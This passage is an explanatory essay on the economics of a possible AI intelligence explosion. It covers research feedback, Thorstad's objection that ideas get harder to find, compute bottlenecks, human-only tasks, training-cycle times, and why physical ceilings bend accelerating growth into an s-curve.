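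This explains how computer chips could have an r of about 5 and still improve at a roughly steady rate. Better chips helped engineers design the next generation, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out, but human engineers supplied most of the effort. Yudkowsky guessed that computers from ten years in the future would have cut Intel's doubling time only from 18 months to 17. If so, a hundredfold improvement in chips made research about 6 percent faster, which implies weak feedback, with an f of about 0.01 and an rf of about 0.06.

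Better chips also brought in revenue that paid for more research, which Yudkowsky's thought experiment leaves out. But even with both kinds of feedback counted, f cannot have been above about 0.2 unless the effort from outside the loop was shrinking, because research effort grew only about a fifth as fast as transistor counts. At that limit, rf would have been 1, and chips would have improved exponentially with no growth in outside effort. If f was lower, growth was steady because the outside effort grew steadily.

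Feedback too weak to cause lasting acceleration can still make growth much faster. Suppose the outside supply of research effort grows at rate h. Total effort then grows at h plus f times the growth rate of output, and in the long run output grows r times as fast as total effort, so output grows at rh/(1 − rf). If rf is 0.5, feedback doubles the long-run growth rate, which then stays constant. An observer who saw growth speed up as the feedback appeared could easily mistake this one-off rise for the start of an explosion.

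AI research seems to have been in roughly this position in 2026. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) splits the feedback into the effect of better algorithms on the capabilities of AI models and the effect of those capabilities on research effort. Multiplying these two effects gives f, and multiplying f by r, the return to research, gives the same condition as above. The paper measures capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a common measure for AI models, and calculates that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. Engineers' reports of how much AI helped them suggested that each point had raised it by about 9 percent since the arrival of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software by themselves.

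Those figures put rf at about 0.6, which would eventually make growth 2.5 times as fast as it would be with outside inputs alone. Both numbers are rough. The 9 percent comes from engineers' own reports. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the return had been rising, so they did not rule out crossing the threshold soon.

The value of f can rise simply because AI improves. Suppose AI does a tenth of a research team's work, and AI and human effort are interchangeable. A 1 percent improvement in AI then raises total effort by 0.1 percent, so f is 0.1. If r is 1.5 and the number of humans stays fixed, progress slows at first. But AI's share of the work grows as AI improves, and once it passes two-thirds, after an 18-fold improvement, rf is above 1 and progress starts to accelerate. AI can also take on new kinds of work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models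 this as a separate feedback channel. It defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency as how much research AI produces on those tasks per unit of computing power.

Most models set f to 1 once AI does all the research, but doubling the number of copies may not double the research effort. A commenter raised this objection in an online discussion of *rebooting the singularity*, a post announcing a paper by Davidson and a co-author. The commenter argued that each new human researcher brings different ideas and training, while each new copy of an AI system is identical. The co-author replied that a laboratory that keeps hiring has to accept weaker and weaker candidates, but one that could duplicate an imaginary star researcher called Ava would get another Ava every time. The commenter accepted this for a few copies, but said that a company staffed entirely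 by Avas would share all of Ava's blind spots.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* raises a related doubt. Its benchmark model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, and the paper rejects this as implausible. Supporters of f = 1 can reply that the first fully automated researchers would by definition be as good as human experts, so the copies would be more like Avas than first-year students. This answers the worry about quality, but not about blind spots.

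If the clones get in each other's way more than humans do, their λ is lower than the human λ in the historical record. Suppose that λ was 0.75 for humans and β is 0.5, so r estimated from human research is 1.5. If λ is only 0.4 for the clones, r after automation is 0.8. An estimate of r can therefore be accurate for past research and above 1, even though r in the closed loop is below 1.

### Thorstad's objection that ideas get harder to find

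In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that an intelligence explosion is unlikely, partly because research gets harder as it advances. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The careless fish in the shallows are caught first, and the wait between catches grows from minutes to hours to weeks.

The argument starts from the premise that almost all research behaves this way beyond some point. In the 1950s, every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs, and by the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries increased spending on agricultural research by more than 60 percent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.

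Thorstad then argues that improving AI is no exception, citing the 18-fold fall in research productivity behind Moore's law. Thorstad also argues that AI systems doing research would face the same problem as humans. Research gets harder for humans partly because there is ever more to learn, and Thorstad concedes that AI would keep up more easily, but argues that the easy discoveries run out no matter who makes them.

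The last premise is that even a small decline in research productivity compounds into a large one over many cycles of self-improvement, and so puts "substantial downward pressure" on growth. Thorstad allows that AI systems might still get a little way beyond current knowledge, but he argues against the idea that they could get many orders of magnitude beyond it.

Progress can accelerate even if research on AI gets harder, for AI researchers as well as for humans. In Jones's equation, rising difficulty means that β is above zero. Acceleration requires only that β be below λ, so any β between zero and λ gives both rising difficulty and accelerating growth. Every finite r above 1 in the table is such a case.

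The compounding fall in research productivity does not mean that growth must slow either, because the workforce compounds too. If r = 2 and λ = 1, then after ten doublings a fixed team produces growth at one thirty-second of its original rate, but there are 1,024 times as many researchers, so overall growth is 32 times as fast. Thorstad's article does not claim that harder doublings must be slower. A footnote limits its point about falling productivity to what a fixed amount of research input can achieve, and in a closed loop the input grows.

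Moore's law is the example closest to AI, but it gives Thorstad's argument little support. If the research workforce had doubled each time transistor counts did, about 21 times, it would have grown two-million-fold, far more than enough to make up for an 18-fold loss in research productivity. Crops support Thorstad better, because with an r of about 0.3 even a fully closed loop would slow down. The disagreement is therefore about how fast difficulty rises in AI research, and the general observation that ideas get harder to find can't settle it.

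A similar confusion affects the criticism of the philosopher Nick Bostrom in Thorstad (2022), the working-paper version of *Against the singularity hypothesis*. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom uses "recalcitrance" for the amount of design effort needed to raise a system's intelligence by one unit. If a system's design effort is proportional to its intelligence, constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth, and growth faster than exponential requires recalcitrance to fall. Bostrom assumed that it falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, citing Moore's law as support. Thorstad replied that chip research had come to need 18 times as much effort, so recalcitrance had been rising.

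Thorstad is right that Bostrom was wrong to suppose that a roughly constant design effort had kept computers doubling in power every 18 months. The effort had grown enormously. But the 18-fold rise is in the research needed for each doubling, while recalcitrance is the research needed for each unit. By the end of the period, a doubling added about two million times as many transistors to a chip as it had at the start, so the research per added transistor fell more than 100,000-fold.

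With λ = 1, recalcitrance falls exactly when r is above 1. At r = 2, each doubling takes 41 percent more research than the last, but the research needed per unit falls by 29 percent. Bostrom's assumption amounts to an infinite r, far more than an explosion requires.

Two parts of Thorstad's objection remain, and the first concerns what should count as output. Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reserves. Thorstad concludes that even rapid growth in hardware or efficiency might produce much slower growth in intelligence. Whether some of these gains are linear depends on the scale used to measure them, such as Elo points. A model that measures output by the number of AI researchers also avoids the problem,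 because doubling efficiency doubles that number. But such a model predicts a growing supply of research labour, and a further argument is needed to show that this would lead to machines vastly more intelligent than people.

The other question is how long r stays above 1. Thorstad criticises the philosopher David Chalmers for arguing from a single case. Chalmers had suggested that a fairly small difference in ability allowed Alan Turing to design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important, so small gains in intelligence might lead to large gains in the next machine. Thorstad answers that this case shows high returns only at the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available.

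Better evidence than Chalmers's has the same limitation. Ord shows that, unless one assumes a particular formula, returns measured over a finite range can neither establish nor rule out a singularity, because growth could behave differently beyond that range. An r above 1 is still evidence that growth will accelerate in the near future, especially if r has not been falling. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* concludes that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, but that the evidence is preliminary and sometimes mixed.

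Progress could also accelerate a lot before r fell below 1. Suppose λ is 1 and β starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.05 with each doubling, so that r falls from 2 to 1 over ten doublings. If the first doubling takes a month, all ten take just under four months, and the tenth takes less than five days. The software would then be a thousand times better, though Thorstad would be right that the easy discoveries were running out.

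## Scarce compute, human-only tasks and the time each cycle takes

In the closed loop described so far, research effort depends only on how many AI researchers the computers can run. Real AI research also needs computing power for experiments and people for tasks that only they can do, and turning a discovery into a better model takes time. Any of these can make progress slow down, or speed up less than expected, even when λ/β is above 1.

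### Experiments on a fixed stock of computers

Researchers usually test an idea about AI by training models with and without it, which takes a lot of computing power, or compute. In a simple model of this, research effort depends on labour, L, and on the compute available for experiments, K:

R = L^α K^(1−α)

Here α is the weight of labour. Raising labour by 1 percent raises research effort by α percent, and raising compute by 1 percent raises it by 1 − α percent. In a closed loop with a fixed stock of computers, L grows in proportion to A while K stays the same, so R grows only as A^α. Jones's law of motion then gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λα−β), which rises with A only if

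λα/β > 1

This is the condition rf > 1 for partial feedback, with f equal to α.

Suppose α is 0.5, λ is 0.6 and β is 0.25. Then λ/β is 2.4, which suggests strong acceleration, but λα/β is only 1.2. Each doubling takes 97 percent as long as the last, compared with 78 percent if α were 1. If the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings take 8.6 months rather than 4.2, and the formula reaches infinity after 29 months rather than less than five. If α were 0.4, λα/β would be 0.96 and progress would slow down, even though λ/β would still be 2.4.

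Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) made a correction of about this size to allow for a fixed stock of computers, which lowered Eth and Davidson's best guess for r from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2.

Historical estimates of r also need correcting, because laboratories' compute grew alongside their staff. Dividing software growth by labour growth alone credits researchers with progress that the extra compute made possible. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses continuously compounded growth rates of about 85 percent a year for labour, 130 percent for compute and 110 percent for software, and gives compute about two-thirds of the weight in research effort. Dividing software growth by labour growth gives an r of 1.3. If compute is also counted as an input, research effort grew by about 115 percent a year,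 and r falls to slightly below 1. In a closed loop with fixed compute, only labour's one-third weight still counts, so λα/β is about 0.3.

### How easily labour replaces compute

The formula L^α K^(1−α) sets no limit on the speed of research. With enough researchers, a single laptop would be all the compute they needed. Whether anything like that is possible depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ percent. The formula above is the case in which σ is exactly 1. The general version is

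R = [αL^ρ + (1−α)K^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. Research effort then approaches (1−α)^(1/ρ) K, which depends only on compute. At σ = 0.5 and α = 0.5, for example, ρ is −1 and the limit is 2K. If labour and compute both start at 1 and compute stays fixed, adding researchers can at most double research effort.

The table shows the effect of adding labour for other values of σ, with α at 0.5 and compute fixed.

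| σ | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | With a million times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 4.9 times | 5.6 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 24 times | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 18 times | 109 times | 1,024 times |
| 1 | 32 times | 1,000 times | no limit |
| 2 | 266 times | about 250,000 times | no limit |

Once compute caps research effort, the growth rate starts to fall, because research keeps getting harder and effort can no longer rise to compensate. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the conditions for long-run acceleration. If σ is above 1, labour can eventually replace compute, and λ/β only has to be above 1, as before. If σ is exactly 1, λα/β has to be above 1. If σ is below 1, acceleration can last only if β is negative, meaning that research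 gets easier as it advances. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, since even a fixed team of humans would then make accelerating progress.

These conditions barely constrain the first few doublings. If σ were 0.91, growth would eventually have to stop accelerating, but the limit on research effort would be about a thousand times the starting level. If σ were 0.5, the limit would matter almost immediately.

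Most estimates of σ come from other industries. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, recounts an argument from Epoch AI based on an estimate that σ is 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch AI argued that if σ were similar in AI research, a software-only explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient.

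Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ in AI research itself, using 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They examined how each company's ratio of research compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The ratio rose so much that they estimated σ at 2.58, which would make labour and compute easy to substitute for each other.

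Whitfill and Wu got the opposite result when they changed one assumption. A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so the scarce input might be experiments close in size to the largest current models. They measured the number of these experiments as research compute divided by the compute used to train the company's models. The models had grown so fast that one of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even though compute became cheaper. With the same data, σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

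Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, which they acknowledge could make the second estimate badly wrong. The staff figures include people who work on operations and products, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The first estimate uses somewhat better data, but if its assumptions were right, accounting for model size should not have changed the answer.

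### Whether better software makes experiments cheaper

Davidson's main reply to the compute objection is that a fixed stock of computers can run more experiments as software improves. If AI software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. This in effect doubles both L and K, which doubles research effort for any value of σ. The growth rate is then again proportional to A^(λ−β), so λ/β only has to be above 1 for growth to accelerate.

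This works fully only if the compute needed per experiment falls as fast as the compute needed to run an AI researcher. Experiments mostly train models, while AI researchers are already trained models, so an improvement may help one more than the other. Suppose the number of experiments that the available compute can run grows only as the square root of A. With α = 0.5 and σ = 1, research effort then grows as A^0.75. In the earlier example, where λ/β is 2.4, the number that has to be above 1 becomes 1.8, halfway between the values with and without the compute correction.

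The counterargument to Davidson is that experiments have to grow with frontier models, which is the idea behind Whitfill and Wu's second estimate. Suppose a laboratory tests each idea on a model that uses 1 percent as much compute as its largest training run. Better software makes both the test model and the final model more capable, but the laboratory still doesn't have the compute to run more tests, so the number of useful experiments stays fixed despite the gain in efficiency.

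Forethought gives two answers. First, researchers may be able to learn what they need from experiments that use a shrinking share of the laboratory's compute. OpenAI, for instance, predicted some properties of its model GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much compute. Second, the largest training runs grew much faster over the past decade than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run considerably fewer near-frontier experiments. If those experiments were a true bottleneck, software progress should have slowed, and Davidson says that it did not.

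The historical answer is weaker than it appears. Each increase in scale may have brought new easy improvements, because nobody had tried to design algorithms for models of that size. Eth and Davidson point out in Forethought's earlier study that researchers with a fixed stock of computers would have no new scales to explore, so their returns might diminish faster than in the historical data. The GPT-4 example is better evidence that small experiments can be enough, but OpenAI's predictions covered only certain properties of the model.

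Davidson also doubts that estimates of σ from manufacturing tell us much about AI. They usually come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would multiply labour by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers estimated how fast AI progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast.

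Davidson's final argument starts from the limits in the table. At σ = 0.71, even an unlimited number of superhuman researchers would make software progress less than six times as fast as it is now. Davidson considers any limit below ten times the current speed implausible, because such researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the software. This is a judgement about what they could do with today's computers, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could reasonably believe in a low limit.

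Davidson concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, which would mean that compute bottlenecks do little to slow the early part of an explosion but could stop it later. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software improves training efficiency at least 100,000-fold within a year despite these bottlenecks.

### Tasks that only people can do

Until AI can do every research task, progress also depends on how fast people can do the rest. Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI models this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. In the model, people can do every research task, AI can do only some, and the number of human researchers and the stock of compute are fixed. When the technology, A, improves by 1 percent, AI's efficiency on the tasks it can do rises by η percent. AI also becomes more capable, so the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks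 by μ percent.

Each kind of improvement has its own version of the returns ratio:

efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1−σ)β)

In this model, σ measures how easily one research task can substitute for another, and it is below 1. Growth keeps accelerating only if both ratios are above 1. In the long run, the lower ratio determines the pace of growth, however high the other is.

Efficiency isn't enough if some tasks require people. Suppose that a tenth of the tasks do, and that extra work on one task can't make up for too little on another. If all the human researchers concentrate on that tenth, each of its tasks gets ten times as much human effort as it would if they were spread across all the tasks. Research can then go at most ten times as fast as it would with people alone, even if the computers can run a billion AI researchers. Halving the human-only share would double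 this limit. If tasks can partly make up for each other, halving the share raises the limit by more, quadrupling it at σ = 0.5. That is why 1 − σ appears in the formula for capability returns. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the tasks that do not improve take up a growing share of the total cost and hold back everything else.

Capability isn't enough either, because AI doesn't add researchers by learning new tasks. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 human researchers and enough compute for AI to do the work of 9,000 more. If AI learns to do every task, the laboratory still has the equivalent of 10,000 researchers, and it has to spread the AI labour over more tasks. Unless efficiency improves fast enough, research gets harder faster than the workforce grows, and progress slows.

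In Tadepalli's model, the share of tasks that only humans can do never quite reaches zero. Growth can still accelerate before AI research is fully automated, as long as that share shrinks fast enough, so researchers can test the conditions for acceleration against current data.

For efficiency, Tadepalli gets a ratio of 1.07 by dividing a growth rate of 92 percent a year by the 86 percent annual growth in research staff at leading laboratories, both continuously compounded. The 92 percent combines four estimates. The main one measures the rate of decline in the compute needed to run a model that gets a given score on a graduate-level science test.

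Capability is harder to measure because there is no public list of all AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of its growth to software. Judging by the lengths of the 96 tasks in METR's test, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. On these figures, doubling cumulative research would shrink the human-only share by a factor of about 2.5. With σ at 0.61, that would raise the limit set by human labour about elevenfold. An elevenfold increase is about 3.45 doublings, so the capability returns are 3.45.

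Both central estimates are above 1 but uncertain. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges. In 95 percent of them, the efficiency returns were between 0.45 and 2.52, and the capability returns between 0.60 and 8.22.

| Which returns were above 1 | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
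| Neither | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because that figure depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The more robust result is that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, since its returns were the lower of the two in 80 percent of the simulations. Efficiency growth was also the largest source of uncertainty, and existing estimates of it differ by a factor of ten. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

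METR chose its tasks to test AI systems, so they may differ in length from the tasks in an AI laboratory. This could matter less than it seems, because even at the lowest value Tadepalli considers for the effect of task length, the capability returns would be about 1.4 with the other inputs unchanged.

The efficiency result has much less room for error, and the model leaves out the compute that experiments need. If labour had half the weight in research and the compute needed per experiment did not fall, the efficiency returns of 1.07 would drop to about 0.5.

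### When software and hardware research feed each other

Compute can grow if AI also helps to improve computers. Better software provides more AI researchers to work on chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers to work on software.

The software and hardware feedback loops can cause acceleration together even if neither could alone. Suppose the number of AI researchers is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by chip performance. Suppose also that AI does all software research, where r is 0.8, and 5 percent of hardware research, where r is 5, roughly the historical value for chips. Software research alone would slow down because its r is below 1, and so would hardware research alone, because its r of 5 multiplied by a feedback strength of 0.05 is only 0.25.

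If the number of AI researchers doubles, software effort also doubles, which is enough to sustain a further 0.8 doublings in software efficiency. Hardware effort rises by only 0.05 doublings, but high returns turn this into 0.25 doublings in chip performance. Together, these gains add 1.05 doublings to the number of AI researchers, which is more than the initial doubling, so the combined loop accelerates.

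*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies such connections in a model of the whole economy, which adds a loop in which higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive when the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of research in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. Hard-to-automate tasks did not change this outcome as long as automation advanced fast enough. Tadepalli's model has a similar requirement for capability.

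The result makes a software r slightly below 1 less reassuring, because a small contribution from hardware could be enough to make growth accelerate. But software and hardware research work on different timescales. A new algorithm can be in use within days, while a new generation of chips may need new factories.

### How long each cycle takes

Jones's equation assumes that every improvement, however small, speeds up research immediately. In practice, a laboratory has to train, test and deploy a better model before that model can help to build the next one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time needed for one pass through this feedback loop the "generation time". Ord argues that most models of an intelligence explosion neglect it.

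Take the equation dA/dt = A², with A starting at 1. Its solution is A = 1/(1 − t), which reaches infinity at time 1. In the step-by-step version, each cycle takes one unit of time, and A² is added at the end:

next A = A + A²

| Time | Continuous version | Step-by-step version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | infinite | 2 |
| 2 | | 6 |
| 3 | | 42 |
| 4 | | 1,806 |
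| 5 | | 3,263,442 |

The step-by-step version also grows faster than exponentially. A doubles in the first cycle, triples in the second and grows sevenfold in the third, and soon its number of digits roughly doubles with each cycle. But A never reaches infinity, because only a finite number of cycles can finish by any given date, and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if cycles get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

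Singular growth therefore requires cycle times to shrink fast enough for infinitely many cycles to fit into a finite period. Solomonoff's series of 2, 1, 0.5 years and so on does this, because its cycles total four years. If the nth cycle took 2/n years (2, 1, 0.67, 0.5 and so on), cycle times would also approach zero, but their total would grow without limit. Ord proves that a singularity requires both a finite total for the cycle times and an A that grows without limit, so larger gains in each cycle cannot make up for cycle times that shrink too slowly.

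Suppose no cycle in Solomonoff's example can be shorter than three months. The first four doublings take 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 years, and each one after that takes another 0.25. At the end of the fourth year, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start instead of infinitely fast. From then on, their speed grows exponentially, by a factor of 16 every year.

The minimum cycle time has little effect while the doublings predicted by the continuous formula are much longer than a cycle. In the A² example, if a cycle took 0.01 units of time instead of 1, the formula would be fairly accurate until A was in the tens. But with r = 3, λ = 1 and a first doubling of one month, the formula predicts that all the doublings after the fifth would take about eight days in total. The most powerful models now take months to train, so if each doubling required a new one, the formula would break down well before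 the fifth doubling.

Some feedback loops are much faster than others. According to Ord, improving the software tools that surround a model can take seconds, while improving its main training process takes months and developing a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines would take decades. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon if the model itself does not change.

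Ord thinks it plausible that, once cycles reach their minimum length, each one will improve AI by a roughly constant proportion. In that case, growth would speed up while AI took over research and shortened the cycles, then settle at a much faster exponential rate. If each cycle instead brought a larger proportional gain than the last, as in the A² example, growth would keep accelerating, but the minimum cycle time would prevent it from reaching infinity in a finite time.

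### Shorter training runs and their limits

Training runs take months partly because companies choose to make them that long. Forethought points out that a company could use some of its efficiency gains to finish sooner. For example, if new algorithms made a two-month run 30 times as efficient, the company could cut it to about 20 days and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model. When progress is fast, a model that takes months to train may be out of date before it is finished, so companies would have good reason to shorten their runs. Eth and Davidson argue that if each run were somewhat shorter than the last, training time could eventually approach zero, so it would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

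An efficiency gain used to shorten a training run can't also be used to improve the model. In this example, the company uses about a third of its efficiency doublings to shorten the run. If all software progress came from training efficiency and r were 1.4, the two-thirds left for better models would give an r of about 0.95. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that it may be impossible to keep r above 1 while making each run shorter than the last.

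Training also includes calculations that must run in order, because each depends on the previous result. Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that extra compute lets researchers run more experiments side by side, but shortening each experiment takes technological advances such as faster chips. Ord likewise expects training time to reach a minimum that no further improvement can reduce.

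Trammell applies the same reasoning to research as a whole, arguing that only so much research effort can be useful at once. However many engineers join a robot factory today, its productivity will not double in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over. Jones's equation has no such limit. Its λ allows for duplicated work, but doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same factor, so a large enough workforce could make any improvement almost instantly, which Trammell finds implausible.

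Better tools can raise the ceiling. For example, an accurate simulation of the factory would let engineers test many changes at once, and better ways of coordinating AI systems would let a project use more of them. If these tools improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual condition for an explosion still holds. If they improve more slowly than research effort grows but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens, but later. If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising.

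AI agents may be easier to coordinate than human researchers, since new copies can start with everything the others have learned. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time gain when AI takes over research, but not to remove the ceiling. Hardly anyone has measured how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model more efficient to train, for a fixed time to find the team size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

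## Why a ceiling must bend accelerating growth into an s-curve

Scarce compute, tasks that only humans can do and slow training runs limit how fast a technology can improve. The technology also has a ceiling, which is the highest output it can reach under stated conditions, such as a fixed stock of computers. Output that rises steeply and then levels off towards a ceiling follows an s-curve.

### Two kinds of s-curve

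The best-known s-curve is the logistic, a common model of bacteria filling a dish or a disease spreading through a town. Its equation is

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/A*)

where A* is the ceiling and k is the growth rate when A is very small. At first A/A* is close to zero, so growth is almost exponential. As A approaches A*, the term in brackets approaches zero and growth stops.

Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of k(1 − A/A*), which falls from the start. If k is 10 percent a year and the ceiling is 1,000, the growth rate is 9.9 percent when A is 10, 9 percent at 100, 5 percent at 500 and 1 percent at 900. The yearly gain rises from about 1 to 9 to 25 at the first three levels, and starts to shrink only after A passes half the ceiling, the curve's inflection point. A logistic therefore never accelerates in the sense of a rising growth rate. On a logarithmic axis it starts as a nearly straight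 line and bends downward.

A closed loop with r above 1 that runs into a ceiling follows a different s-curve, whose growth rate rises and then falls. This curve is s-shaped on a logarithmic axis too, bending upward and then downward. In the version Ord describes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the growth rate holds steady between the rise and the fall because cycles have reached their minimum length.

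### Why r has to fall below 1

Suppose a technology's output can double only 20 more times before it reaches its ceiling, while research continues and the total effort spent keeps doubling. Each doubling of effort uses up r of those 20 doublings of output. If r stayed at 1 or above, output would reach the ceiling within 20 doublings of effort, and the next doubling would have to push output past it. So r has to fall below 1, and in the long run it has to approach zero, because its values over all later doublings of effort can't add up to more than 20.

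If r starts above 1, it eventually falls to 1, and acceleration in a fully closed loop ends. With partial feedback, acceleration ends sooner, when r falls to 1/f.

The argument assumes that a ceiling exists. *The future of growth* (Vinding, 2017) collects physicists' estimates of the ultimate limits. Seth Lloyd calculated that computers would reach the theoretical limits of computation within about 250 years if Moore's law continued. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman put the outer limit at 600 years, even for a civilisation that spreads through space at the speed of light. Tom Murphy calculated that if energy use grew by 2.3 percent a year, people would need the Sun's entire output in about 1,350 years.

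Vinding also reports the researcher Caspar Oesterheld's objection that people have confidently predicted limits to growth before, and innovation got round them. Vinding replies that those predictions relied on guesses about food and natural resources, whereas the limits he cites are based on well-tested physics, and that the true limits could just as well be lower. That is a good reason to believe in some ceiling. But Lloyd's limit is forty orders of magnitude, or about 130 doublings, above the computers he started from, which leaves room for enormous acceleration.

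Ord lists several ceilings that might be much closer. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network far short of the best possible algorithm. Training data may lack information that some skills require. Software on a fixed stock of computers must also have a ceiling. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* points out that no program could make a basic calculator think as well as a top human expert.

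Some measures have no ceiling even when the ability behind them does. Ord notes that METR's time horizon could in principle become infinite, which would mean only that an AI system did the kinds of tasks in the test with perfect reliability. The ceiling argument doesn't apply to such a measure, but it does apply to the number of AI researchers that a computer can run, which is the output that matters in a closed loop.

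The argument also assumes that research continues. In a closed loop it can, because the AI researchers already at work remain after the ceiling is reached, though their number stops growing. If they have put in the equivalent of ten years' work at that level, the next doubling of cumulative effort takes ten years and the one after that takes twenty. If something stopped the research instead, output would also level off, but r might still be above 1. World population appears to have stopped accelerating because its feedback loop broke in a similar way.

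The argument does not require r to fall smoothly. Growth could in principle accelerate until the final doubling and then stop abruptly, giving the curve a corner instead of a gentle bend. It could also slow down and speed up again several times.

The argument shows that acceleration must end, but not at what level growth will flatten. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on an online forum, starts from the claim that nothing grows exponentially forever and concludes that AI will level off at about the abilities of a very intelligent human who remembers everything people know. The post gives separate reasons for that level, mainly that AI has already used much of the available text and that new knowledge requires slow experiments. A commenter agreed that growth would follow an s-curve but expected it to level off far above human ability. The commenter argued that neurons fire at most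 about a hundred times a second and that a human brain has to fit through the birth canal, while computers have neither restriction.

### When r falls steadily

To simulate an explosion, Davidson and Houlden had to decide how r gets from its starting value to zero. They assumed that it falls by the same amount each time software doubles and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at r₀ and the ceiling is D doublings away, then after n doublings

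r = r₀(1 − n/D)

r falls to 1 when n/D is 1 − 1/r₀, so growth accelerates for that fraction of the doublings. The fraction is a third if r starts at 1.5, half if it starts at 2 and four-fifths if it starts at 5.

The table applies the rule to software that starts 20 doublings below its ceiling, with λ = 1, an initial r of 2 and a first doubling that takes 30 days. Each later doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before it, where r is measured at the start of the earlier doubling.

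| Doubling | r at its start | Days it takes | Days since the start | Software, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.0 | 30 | 30 | 2 times |
| 2nd | 1.9 | 21 | 51 | 4 times |
| 5th | 1.6 | 8.4 | 86 | 32 times |
| 10th | 1.1 | 3.2 | 109 | 1,024 times |
| 11th | 1.0 | 3.0 | 112 | 2,048 times |
| 12th | 0.9 | 3.0 | 115 | 4,096 times |
| 15th | 0.6 | 5.2 | 127 | about 33,000 times |
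| 17th | 0.4 | 17 | 152 | about 130,000 times |
| 18th | 0.3 | 47 | 199 | about 260,000 times |
| 19th | 0.2 | 236 | 435 | about 520,000 times |
| 20th | 0.1 | 3,780 | 4,216 | about 1 million times |

If r stayed at 2, the formula would reach infinity after 102 days. Because r falls, the software is only about 256 times as good by then as at the start. It improves fastest during the eleventh and twelfth doublings, when its ceiling is still hundreds of times higher. The sixteenth doubling ends on day 136, and the last four doublings take eleven years.

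The final doubling takes ten years in this example largely because r changes only once per doubling. If r fell continuously, the software would get ever closer to the ceiling without reaching it.

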